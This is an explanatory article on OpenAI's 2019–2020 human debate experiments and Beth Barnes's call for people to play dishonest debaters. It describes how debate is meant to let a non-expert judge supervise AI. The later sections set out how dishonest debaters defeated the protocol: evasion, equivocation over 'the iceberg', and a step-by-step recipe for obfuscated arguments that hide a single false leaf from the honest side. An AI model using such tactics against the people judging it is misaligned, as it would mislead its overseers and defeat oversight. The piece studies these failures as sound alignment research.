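# Beth Barnes's 2020 call for people to break OpenAI's human debate experiments

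## What the call asked for and why it was made

On 19 August 2020 Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing AI safety, to help test a debate protocol, the full set of rules for who may say what, which point the debaters pursue next, and what decides the winner. In each debate, two people who understood a question, usually a physics puzzle, argued for different answers before a judge with no expertise in it. The honest debater defended the better answer and made only claims they believed. The dishonest debater defended a worse answer and could use any argument the rules allowed. OpenAI already had trained honest debaters, and *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for people to play the dishonest side and beat them.

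The human debaters stood in for AI systems. Debate is a proposed method for training AI in which two systems argue for rival answers and a less expert judge picks the better one. Before anyone used the method to supervise a system that knew more than its supervisors, the OpenAI team wanted to know whether the better answer would reliably win. In December 2020, Barnes and Paul Christiano, who ran the team, reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and that they had no fix.

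### How a layperson might supervise an expert

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why human approval is a poor training signal for a system with superhuman knowledge of physics. They give the example of a firm that pays a physicist according to how good each answer looks to a layperson. The physicist can earn as much for a plausible wrong answer as for a right one, with less work. They also describe an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the two-dimensional clip shown to the human evaluator.

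*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting a second expert against the first. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has an incentive to expose whatever the other got wrong. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where this holds.

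"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them resigns because they see nothing more they could say to change the judge's mind.

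The full case for an answer is an argument tree, in which a claim is split into supporting sub-claims, and each of those is split again until the pieces are small enough to judge. A debate follows only one path down the tree, so the players in this one don't list everything that bears on the choice. If both players are strong, each steers towards the opponent's weakest point, so the outcome on that path is evidence about the paths they didn't take. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess a single move can compare two Go professionals by watching a game and seeing who wins.

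Barnes later explained the idea on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, by comparing debate with iterated amplification, a related proposal in which a person answers hard questions by handing sub-questions to copies of a model. The questions and sub-questions form a tree, and amplification trains a model to imitate every part of it. In a debate, two models represent the tree internally, and the judge can "verify properties of the whole tree just by looking at one path".

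Irving and colleagues made this precise by replacing the human judge with a simple algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, a time that stays manageable as the question grows). If such a judge checks a single agent's answer and supporting evidence, it can solve the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If two agents debate perfectly, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger.

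Counting primes is an example. Alice states how many primes there are below 2^100 and how many of them are in the lower half of that range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after a hundred rounds they have narrowed about 10^30 numbers down to one. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then tests that number for primality. Bob needs to know at every step which half contains the error, and Irving and colleagues guaranteed this by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

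The only experiment with results in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program saw six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, after each had committed to a digit, the judge chose the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, the liar could change its answer, and the figure was 74.4%. The programs searched for useful pixels but made no arguments, so the experiment didn't show how a person would fare against a fluent liar.

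### People in place of machines

AI systems of the time could not debate a hard question in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed replacing the two AI debaters with people and keeping the human judge. The experiments would test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest.

The word "winning" matters because, if an experimenter picks two debaters at random, the honest one may win because most people are reluctant or unpractised liars. A trained model may not have that handicap. Irving and Askell had seen how easily this could spoil a test in an informal game, where two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could always have ruined the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name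 as many details of the picture as possible, since a person making up details under time pressure soon gets stuck.

The liar won one of Irving and Askell's other trials, a debate between experts on whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The layperson in the room had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice, so the misunderstanding was never corrected. When Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in a second expert debate, every judge identified the liar. These were too few debates to show much about how often the honest debater wins, but they persuaded Irving and Askell that the structure of a debate matters a great deal.

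Irving and colleagues had already set out in their 2018 paper what such experiments would need to show. They assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, although in real training both agents could argue for the same answer. If the honest player wins against every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play as well as possible would become honest. But an experiment can only test the honest player against the liars who take part.

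### The team and its loop

The human debates were a small part of a small team's work. In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, Christiano (2020) wrote that OpenAI's Reflection team had seven people that October. The team put about 20% of its effort into human debates together with conceptual research on tasks no one knew how to oversee. About 60% went to training language models on tasks too hard for people to evaluate, such as summarising more text than the human trainers had time to read. The rest went to applying basic alignment methods to OpenAI's commercial service.

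The team called the work with people "Reflection-Humans". In the second half of 2019 its main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. They tried various kinds of question, judge and format, and by the last quarter of the year had settled on a loop, which Barnes and colleagues set out in five steps:

1. Run debates and see whether they work.
2. If they work reliably, try harder to break them, with more debates, harder questions, attacks by people inside and outside the team, or a bounty.
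3. If they fail, identify the problem and make it precise, through practical examples, a theoretical description or both.
4. Design a new rule that deals with the problem and doesn't obviously create another.
5. Build that rule into the debate in a form that people can actually use.

At the end of 2019 the team was still testing its rules mostly on itself, because failures were easy to find. It planned to try seriously to break the protocol once it had one it believed in. In the August 2020 post, Barnes began that attempt by asking outsiders to break the protocol, with the bounty held in reserve. By then she expected the honest debater to win if they understood why their answer was good and had practised a little. This was somewhat uncertain, since the 2019 list of open problems included arguments too big for either debater to understand.

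The loop could end with a protocol that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious dishonest play the team could find. It could also end with evidence that debate fails, ideally a precise account of why it cannot work for some class of questions, though a single question with a dishonest strategy that reliably won would also count. Evidence of failure would be much easier to trust, because anyone could inspect a strategy that reliably won, whereas a long run of honest wins might only mean that no one had thought of the right trick yet. Barnes and colleagues conceded in a footnote that even a protocol no human could beat might fail against superhuman debaters.

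### Why the target was 90%

The team's first plan looked more like an ordinary psychology experiment. Two debaters would take turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Large numbers of workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would then read the transcripts and choose an answer. The team would compare their accuracy with two baselines. One was the accuracy of judges who had seen only the question. The other, which is harder to beat, was the accuracy of judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

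The team abandoned this plan for several reasons. MTurk workers rushed, even after screening. The team then switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The honest debater can in theory always steer the argument to the point where the other side is wrong, but the dishonest debater often avoided this by drawing attention elsewhere. The team also already expected to replace the procedure, so there was little reason to measure it precisely with a careful statistical comparison.

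So Barnes and colleagues instead set a threshold, which was also much quicker to measure. Judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Both experimenters and participants should also feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

A comparison with a baseline can show that debate helps. If judges are right 55% of the time before a debate and 70% after it, that is a solid finding given enough judgements. But the dishonest side still wins three debates in ten, and if those wins share a method, a system trained to win will find it and use it every time. A 90% threshold leaves less room for such a method, but it is still an average over whichever debaters happened to play. Barnes and colleagues noted that optimal play will be honest if the judge prefers honesty more than half the time against *every*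 dishonest strategy. A rate of 51% against the best possible liar would therefore be enough, even though 95% against mediocre liars would not be.

Another weakness of the threshold is that a score of 90% doesn't on its own show how much the debate contributed. The team dealt with this partly by looking for questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong unaided. Irving and Askell, by contrast, had doubted that an absolute result like this would carry over from simple experiments to advanced AI. They had more hope for relative results, such as one debate structure reliably beating another. The threshold was probably the better tool for a team that was still changing its rules, because a handful of debates can be enough to show that a set of rules falls far short of it.

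### The terms of the call

The team wanted what Barnes called "adversarial collaborators", outsiders who would try hard to win dishonestly but cooperate in designing a fair test. The post listed five qualities candidates should have, including being very good at argument and deception, being free during the daytime in California, and knowing enough physics to understand the problem set. The problems were mostly harder questions from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, a book of short conceptual puzzles, plus a few puzzles and paradoxes from probability and statistics.

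Barnes also wanted participants to believe that some dishonest strategy ought to win. She gave no reason, but the requirement fits the worry that dishonest debaters might not try hard. Someone with a particular attack in mind will work at it, while someone who expects the truth to come out may give up early, which would make an honest win weak evidence that debate favors honesty.

The last quality the call asked for was a willingness to fight hard in the debates while being constructive about the experiment's rules. The team needed this because people can't do everything the protocol required. For example, the protocol included cross-examination, which means questioning a debater as they were when they made a statement, before they knew how the debate would continue. With an AI system, one can save a copy at that point and question it later. With people, one of the team's substitutes was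 to rewind the debate whenever a debater gave an answer the opponent hadn't expected, but a losing player could stall forever by forcing one rewind after another. Winning this way exploits a hole in the experiment's rules and has no bearing on debates between AI systems. By contrast, if a dishonest debater keeps winning by using "the iceberg's displacement" in one sense to defend one step and in another sense to defend the next, the flaw would lie in the debate mechanism, because an AI system could do the same to a human judge.

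Barnes drew this distinction in the post, and expected a pilot with a few collaborators to turn up some holes that had nothing to do with debate. The distinction is reasonable, but an experimenter can also use it to protect a favoured protocol, by blaming an awkward loss on a hole in the rules or on an honest debater who hadn't practised enough. Having the attackers help write the rules reduces that risk somewhat.

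If the team fixed the flaws and still saw no problem with debate, it would probably try harder to break it, for example by bringing in more people or offering prizes for dishonest wins. The post offered dishonest debaters no pay, though Barnes asked readers whether pay or prizes would change their minds. A later edit offered $30 an hour to people willing to become trained honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over at least two months. At that minimum, each would work a little over forty hours and earn about $1,300.

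The honest side was the first to get money and training. This made sense because a dishonest win means little if the honest debater was incompetent. But it also set practised, paid debaters against unpaid newcomers, and Irving and Askell had warned that an honest win is misleading when only the dishonest debaters are weak. A dishonest win under those conditions would be stronger evidence.

The public replies were few and friendly. One reader called the post's wish list one of their favourite job requirements ever, and another said it sounded fun but that they probably didn't have time. A third posted a planned summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. Nobody volunteered in the thread, but Barnes had given an email address, so the comments may not show how many people came forward.

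## How the human debates worked

One of the questions was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating block of ice with a large air bubble inside it melts. The puzzle comes from Epstein's *Thinking Physics* (1979), where three icebergs float in bathtubs full to the brim. One contains air, one contains unfrozen water, and one has a railway spike stuck in it. Epstein meant the puzzle to catch readers who had got everything else right.

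When a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside melts, the water level stays the same. An ordinary floating iceberg pushes aside its own weight of water, so when it melts, it becomes that much water and fills the space it took up below the surface. To account for the bubble, Epstein asks the reader to imagine moving it to the top of the iceberg and piercing it. The iceberg's weight hasn't changed, so it still pushes aside the same amount of water, and the bubble is now a hollow in an ordinary iceberg.

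### Choosing a question and fixing its meaning

Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a written text that the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw only a few quotations. They preferred physics questions because the judge has to follow unfamiliar concepts, a difficulty they thought debate would have to overcome. A good question needed little formal mathematics and had no single decisive argument, and the experimenters could understand it well enough to tell which claims in a debate were false.

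The debaters also had to understand *why* their answer was right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. Barnes and colleagues didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only reason for an answer is having seen it happen.

Other questions looked fine until someone tried to write the dishonest argument and found that a different answer was quite reasonable. The iceberg question has some of this problem too. On Physics Forums, a user called neorich disputed Epstein's answer because air has weight. Neorich argued that the iceberg pushes aside a little extra water to support the air in its bubble, so the level must drop when the air escapes. The effect is tiny, since a litre of air weighs little more than a gram, and the surrounding air partly offsets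 it by buoying up the ice above the waterline. But a dishonest debater could still spend a whole debate on it.

Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer" to keep debates away from such disputes. Debaters could ask this person what the question meant. The question-definer knew about as much physics as a judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer to the problem, but could read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications the author usually made. For instance, Epstein's other bathtub puzzles ignore the surrounding air, so a question-definer could rule that the weight of the air in the bubble doesn't count.

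### Why open argument failed

In the early debates, the players simply wrote to each other, and the dishonest player often dodged awkward questions. In one exchange about the icebergs, the honest player asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest player asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked why the honest player gave the same answer for two icebergs with different densities. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest player was pretending not to understand, to gain time and take control of the conversation.

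Judges struggled to keep track of which objections each side had answered. The debaters often repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive points instead of narrowing the debate to a disagreement.

A more attentive judge wouldn't necessarily have helped. Barnes told Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, that a listener who doesn't understand a physics problem can't tell which alleged mistake to look into when two physicists discussing it each say the other has made one. The debaters know which mistake is real, so she wanted rules that used their knowledge.

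Dishonest players also did well by setting the framework for the discussion, breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. Honest players tended to do worse when they spent the debate attacking that framework than when they presented their own case. The team responded by having both players write at the same time. Each had to make a positive case and could attack the other's.

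### A structured round

Under the rules at the end of 2019, one player defended a claim and the other defended an objection to it. A round went like this:

1. Both players write an argument of two to four supporting claims. These claims, together with the statement they support, must fit into 250 characters, or roughly forty words.
2. Each player writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. They can object to a particular claim or to how the claims fit together.
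3. Each player concedes or challenges the objections they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of their own argument.
4. The players take one challenged objection and make it the subject of the next round. This step is called recursion.

The debate stops when no challenged objection remains or the players reach a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides who won the last round, reading the earlier ones only for context, and that player wins the debate.

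These rules make the evasion in the uneven-ice exchange much harder. A player who doesn't want to discuss an objection has to accept it, and if a player rejects it, the outcome of the entire debate may depend on it. The 2019 rules didn't specify which challenged objection to pursue when there were several, so the team let the dishonest player choose, which made the test harder for the honest side.

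The judge was told to assume that at least one player was perfectly honest. A player caught in one clear lie therefore lost, and the judge could rely on any claim both players accepted. This is much easier than weighing two long arguments about physics. The assumption could be false in real training, where both systems might lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that this wouldn't change which strategy is best, but they worried about how a system would learn that strategy. If a judge rewards only complete honesty, a system that lies slightly less than before may get no reward.

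By December 2020 the players were giving competing answers to a question, and the judge was choosing the better one. Barnes and Christiano made this change because "true" and "false" are less clear than they seem. For example, "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false because France has no king, but a judge can still say which of two answers to a question about him is more helpful.

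### The two meanings of "the iceberg"

The players had so little room for definitions that they often had to use ambiguous phrases, and recursion made this worse by separating each step of an argument from its context. For example, in Barnes and colleagues' iceberg debates, the dishonest player argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

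The argument has two steps. The iceberg's displacement increases, and if its displacement increases, the water spills over. Each step is true on some reading of "the iceberg":

| What "the iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ice alone | Yes, because more of the ice is now under water | No, because the ice is only taking up room the air had occupied |
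| The ice and the air together | No, because the total weight is the same | Yes |

The dishonest player answers an attack on the first step by saying they meant the ice alone, and an attack on the second by saying they meant the ice and the air. The argument fails because the two steps don't both hold on the same reading, but a judge looking at only one step sees a reasonable claim with a reasonable defence.

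The honest player can point out the switch, but this takes up limited space, and the judge has to compare two parts of the debate. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. They couldn't just tell judges to punish ambiguity, because the honest player would inevitably write ambiguous sentences too. Displacement is a fairly easy concept, so they expected the problem to get much worse with harder ones.

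Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She gave this up because no one can list every reply to an opponent who is looking for gaps. Instead, debaters could cross-examine an earlier version of their opponent, an idea that Barnes told Filan came through Chelsea Voss. Under this rule, a statement means whatever the debater who wrote it would have said it meant just after writing it.

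In the iceberg debate, the honest player asks a copy of the opponent, saved at that moment, whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning:

- If it answers "only the ice", the honest player accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the conclusion that the water spills.
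- If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest player attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air doesn't sink but escapes.
- If it gives different answers on different occasions, the honest player can show the judge the contradiction.
- If it refuses to answer, the honest player can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion.

The 2019 rules limited questions and answers to 200 characters each. A player could ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer they liked. The questioning happened outside the main debate, so the judge only needed to read the exchanges a player chose to quote.

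Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical cases, though Barnes and colleagues thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. It also depends on the honest player having a good idea of what the opponent will say. They justified this assumption by supposing that the two AI debaters would be copies of the same model and each would know everything the other knew, which isn't true of two people debating physics.

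### How people stood in for saved copies

When the team used rewinding instead of saved copies, the debaters told each other beforehand as much as they could about what they meant, to make surprises rare. After a rewind, the player who had given the unexpected answer committed to an answer, and the two replayed the debate from the statement in question. If they finished without another rewind, each had correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, so the result was much the same as questioning a saved copy.

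The other method used teams of two. In the 2019 version, which the researchers hadn't yet tested, both players' partners left the room. If Alice suspected that Bob had changed his meaning to suit the debate, Bob's partner came back, read the debate only as far as the original statement, and answered the same question. Alice's partner then saw the whole debate and both answers and guessed which answer came from Bob's partner. A correct guess won the debate for Alice's team.

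A commenter on the 2019 report pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of persuading the judge should demand the test immediately. By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler version with no guessing, in which a teammate who had read only as far as the original statement answered the cross-examination questions in the debater's place. This removed the incentive to gamble on a guess and gave debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes on what they meant.

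### Later changes to the rules

Barnes published the call for volunteers between the two reports and put its detailed rules in a separate document linked from the post. The volunteers may therefore have used only some of the changes that Barnes and Christiano described that December.

One change concerned who chooses the next point. If the choice passes between the players at random, a dishonest player can return to the same question whenever they get to choose, and the debate may never reach anything a judge can understand. Barnes worried about this as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that produces endless draws is useless for training.

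Barnes and Christiano therefore made players give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. After each round, both players said whether they were willing to do so. If only one was, that player chose. If both were, one was picked at random. If neither was, the debate ended. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice takes away two. An honest player who needs five choices to reach the opponent's mistake loses ten points but gains 100 by winning. A dishonest player facing a sound argument can keep giving up points, but there is no mistake to find. The incentive works only if the honest player knows where to look, and they may not if the argument is large enough.

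A second change dealt with claims that are individually true but misleading together. A dishonest player might say that the bubble makes the iceberg float higher, and that the ice sinks lower once the air has gone. Together these claims suggest that the water will rise, but both are true, so the honest player has no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round: which answer was better, given everything the players had said in that round? The honest player could choose to debate this question next and explain why the true claims didn't support the conclusion.

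Probabilities needed a different scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest player says 98% and the dishonest player says 99.99%. If the player whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest player wins 98 times in 100. A system trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

Barnes and Christiano replaced a simple win or loss with a score that compares the probabilities the two players gave to the outcome. Suppose the honest player gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest player gives it 99.99%. In the usual logarithmic form, the dishonest player gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, if the claim is true, and the honest player gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, if it is false. Over a hundred such claims, the dishonest player would gain about two points from the 98 true ones and lose more than ten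 on the two false ones. The honest player would come out ahead despite losing most of the contests, so the debaters had to aim for the highest expected score rather than the most wins.

This still left a problem with claims that depend on each other. A dishonest player might rest their case on two claims, A and B, when the honest player knows that at least one is false but not which. If the honest player treats the claims as independent and gives each a 50% chance, they concede a 25% chance that both are true. Under the new rules, the honest player answered the second question on the assumption that the opponent's answer to the first was right. They could then give A a 50% chance, and B no chance if A was true.

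### The judges

At the end of each debate, a judge who knew little physics read the last round. The call describes a process for selecting good judges through MTurk, but Barnes and Christiano name Positly, another service for recruiting people online. They found that Positly workers judged poorly, at least partly because the workers weren't paying attention or didn't reason carefully.

The researchers screened judges with a short test. Applicants had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one question *wrong* on a physics quiz that was much easier than the debate problems. Someone who found the quiz easy might have solved the iceberg puzzle unaided, so their verdict would be little evidence of how well the debate worked. The test selected careful people who still needed the debaters' help, roughly like a competent supervisor whose AI system knows more than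 they do.

The call gave judges five minutes for the final round, half the time the team allowed for a whole debate in 2019. Under the 2019 character limits, the arguments and objections in one round totaled at most 1,000 characters, or fewer than 200 words. Even if judges also needed material from earlier rounds, they could spend most of the five minutes working out what "the iceberg" meant.

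## How a false argument can hide its flaw

Cross-examination and paying to choose the next point both help an honest player who knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. But in the second half of 2019, the team found a debate in which the honest player didn't know where the flaw was.

### The water-pipe debate

Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther, and she believed that, without friction, neither would. If one jet went farther with no loss of energy, someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. A correct argument for the dishonest answer would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss in real pipes.

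But she also had an argument for the dishonest side that involved no such loss. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid moves faster, if its height doesn't change and it loses no energy. Applying this to the pipes suggested that one had higher pressure, which should make its water squirt farther. As the honest player, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but Barnes and colleagues report that she couldn't point to the flaw.

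A similar problem in *Physics 101*, a set of lecture slides, suggests where the flaw may have been. A bucket drains through a hole at the bottom and through a pipe that leaves near the top and bends down to the level of the hole. Water comes out of both at the same speed because both streams meet the air at the same height. The pressure can vary inside the bucket and the pipe, but at each outlet it equals the pressure of the surrounding air. If Barnes's pipes were like these, the bad step was probably the plausible claim that higher pressure makes water squirt farther. She knew the conclusion was false because of the perpetual motion machine, but that didn't help her find the bad step.

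The judge could compare the two cases as a whole, since the argument about perpetual motion is simpler and more compelling. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on this, because the judge would again have to weigh two large arguments.

Under the rules of the experiments, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest player could therefore force a draw, or even win, with an argument too long or confusing for either player to follow. The researchers called this the long computation problem.

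Barnes and colleagues also described a numerical version. In the prime-counting debate of the 2018 paper, Bob always knew which half of the range had a wrong count. Suppose instead that both players can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate over longer ones, but know the true total for the whole range. The dishonest player claims a total that is eight too high, estimates the count for each half, and then raises both estimates equally so that they add up to the false total. Each half's count is then four too high on average, and the honest player's estimates are too rough to show which half to attack.

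The next split leaves an average excess of two, and the one after that leaves one. After ten splits the average excess is 8/1,024, so if the estimates are fairly accurate, the final count will be correct in roughly 127 out of 128 debates, and the judge who checks it will find nothing wrong.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when playing well takes too much computation. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano added that dishonest players could frequently bring this about in ordinary language, in a way that was hard to tell from honest play. They called the result an obfuscated argument. It resembles a certain kind of honest argument closely:

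| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument it resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What both players know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| Flawed steps | A few, and neither player knows where | None, but a few would be enough to ruin it |
| Size | Too large to find a flaw by searching at random | Too large to find a flaw by searching at random |
| What the opponent says | There is a flaw, but I don't know where | There is a flaw, but I don't know where |
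| What the judge finds on checking one step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

The judge has no good rule for deciding between an obfuscated argument and a long honest one. If the judge accepts an argument until someone finds the flaw, the obfuscated argument wins. But a judge who rejects an argument as soon as the opponent insists that there must be a flaw somewhere will also reject every long honest argument.

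The honest player could escape by convincing the judge that a flaw in their own argument would be easy to find, because the opponent's failure to find one would then be evidence that there wasn't one. Barnes and Christiano therefore added the condition that the honest player can't do this. A flaw may not be easy to find, or the honest player may not know whether it would be. Even if they do know, they may know it from having seen many similar examples, which is hard to convey to a judge in a debate.

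The dishonest debater also needs far less effort than the honest one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as one where the dishonest debater has an efficient strategy that forces the honest debater to solve an intractable problem to win.

### The recipe

Barnes and Christiano gave a general method for building these arguments, which works whether or not the answer you have to defend is true:

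1. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would really help your case if the judge accepted it.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Whichever of these the opponent challenges, defend it in the same way.

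Each time, the dishonest player has a good chance of ending up with a true claim to defend. Otherwise, they have a false claim that they are allowed to assume elsewhere in the argument. After enough repetitions, they are either defending a true claim or have so many substantial false claims to work with that they can easily support almost any conclusion.

Cross-examination doesn't help much here, although it worked against the two meanings of "the iceberg". A saved copy of the dishonest player can answer every question clearly and consistently, because the player never needs to know where the flaw is and the argument doesn't depend on changing the meaning of anything.

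Barnes and Christiano used formal logic to show how an argument can hide its flaw. Let F be a false claim and let A be a claim with an even chance of being true. The dishonest player argues for F by claiming both A and A ⇒ F ("A implies F"). An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but a player who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

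If the honest player challenges A, the dishonest player picks another even-chance claim, B, and supports A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If the honest player challenges A ⇒ F, the dishonest player picks C and supports it with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). These four claims are the leaves of the tree, the claims at the bottom that the judge might have to check. Exactly one of them is false:

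| Is A true? | Is the added claim true? | The only false leaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

For example, suppose A is false and B is true. Then B ⇒ A is false because its premise is true and its conclusion is false. The claims (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A and A ⇒ F are both true because their premises are false. Both leaves supporting A ⇒ F are also true because their conclusions are true.

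The player can keep splitting claims in this way, replacing any claim X with Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X, where Y is any claim with an even chance of being true. If X is true, both new claims are true because both end in X. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and Y's truth determines which. A false original claim therefore produces a tree with exactly one false leaf, however many times the player splits it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the opponent "can do no better than random guessing" to find that leaf. After d rounds of splitting, the tree has 2^d leaves, so an honest opponent choosing at random reaches the false one with probability 1 in 2^d, which is 1 in 32 at depth 5 and 1 in 1,024 at depth 10.

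All this takes the dishonest player little work, because a debate follows a single path. At depth 10 they write only twenty claims, two for each split, but anyone who wanted to be sure of finding the flaw would have to be ready to check all 1,024 leaves.

Nobody argues about physics by asserting that (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, and a judge would be right to find such a claim odd. The logic shows that a single error can be spread this thinly, but not whether a person can do the same with claims that sound natural.

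### A number with hidden factors

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to recover. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest player runs a test showing that it does, and supports the test with a two-step proof: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as having such factors.

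The dishonest player picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. They choose X so that, as far as either player can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be wrong. The honest player knows that at least one is false but not which. If they could reliably tell, they could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The dishonest player can likewise claim that some step in the honest player's proof must be wrong but that they can't say which.

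*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, describes a version with many intervals instead of two. The dishonest player divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent has no better way to find a false one than to check every interval.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because the two arguments look so different. Proofs that such tests work are fairly short, and a mistake in one should be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The honest player could explain this to the judge, who could then treat the failure to find a mistake as good evidence that the proof is sound. One reader asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the honest proof, which does seem feasible here. Judges could also learn to reject any argument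 that depends on the opponent's failure to factor a large number. Still, mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so the failure to find a mistake isn't always good evidence.

A commenter on the 2024 post thought there might be a more general solution. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many different leaves. This is easy with factors, but the commenter suspected that it is often hard, and that one might be able to recognise the hard cases. If so, the problem would affect only special questions.

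The physics debates are evidence against this hope, because nobody chose those questions for their hidden structure. Barnes said on AXRP that an obfuscated argument doesn't have to involve a task known to be intractable. A dishonest player can make many confusing claims about physics and keep supporting each one with more claims.

### The physics trees

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published dishonest trees for three of them, about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each point in a tree is a sub-question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answer is supposed to follow from the dishonest answers to the questions below it. In one tree, for example, answering yes to two sub-questions is supposed to establish that "It speeds up" is correct.

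Such a tree has a flaw if an answer doesn't follow from the ones below it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every point. At the early branches, where the honest player must choose a direction, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake. A reader of the ball example noticed that the honest player had doubted every component equally, as if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

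The tactic also worked outside the structured rules. Barnes and Christiano linked to free-text debates in which players had used it. It was less clearly useful there, because a dishonest player who can write anything has many easier ways to confuse the judge.

Banning long arguments in which every step has to be right would exclude these trees, but it could also exclude honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano built parts of two honest trees for comparison. The tree for a question called "Switch" already had around thirty points when less than half of it had been expanded. The tree for the three icebergs had more than twenty, and only one branch had reached a leaf. Epstein's explanation of the air bubble takes a few sentences, but a layperson who has to verify each step needs a much longer one.

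Barnes and Christiano thought the honest player would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular point in the iceberg tree, because the point's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The honest player would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy from both water and air.

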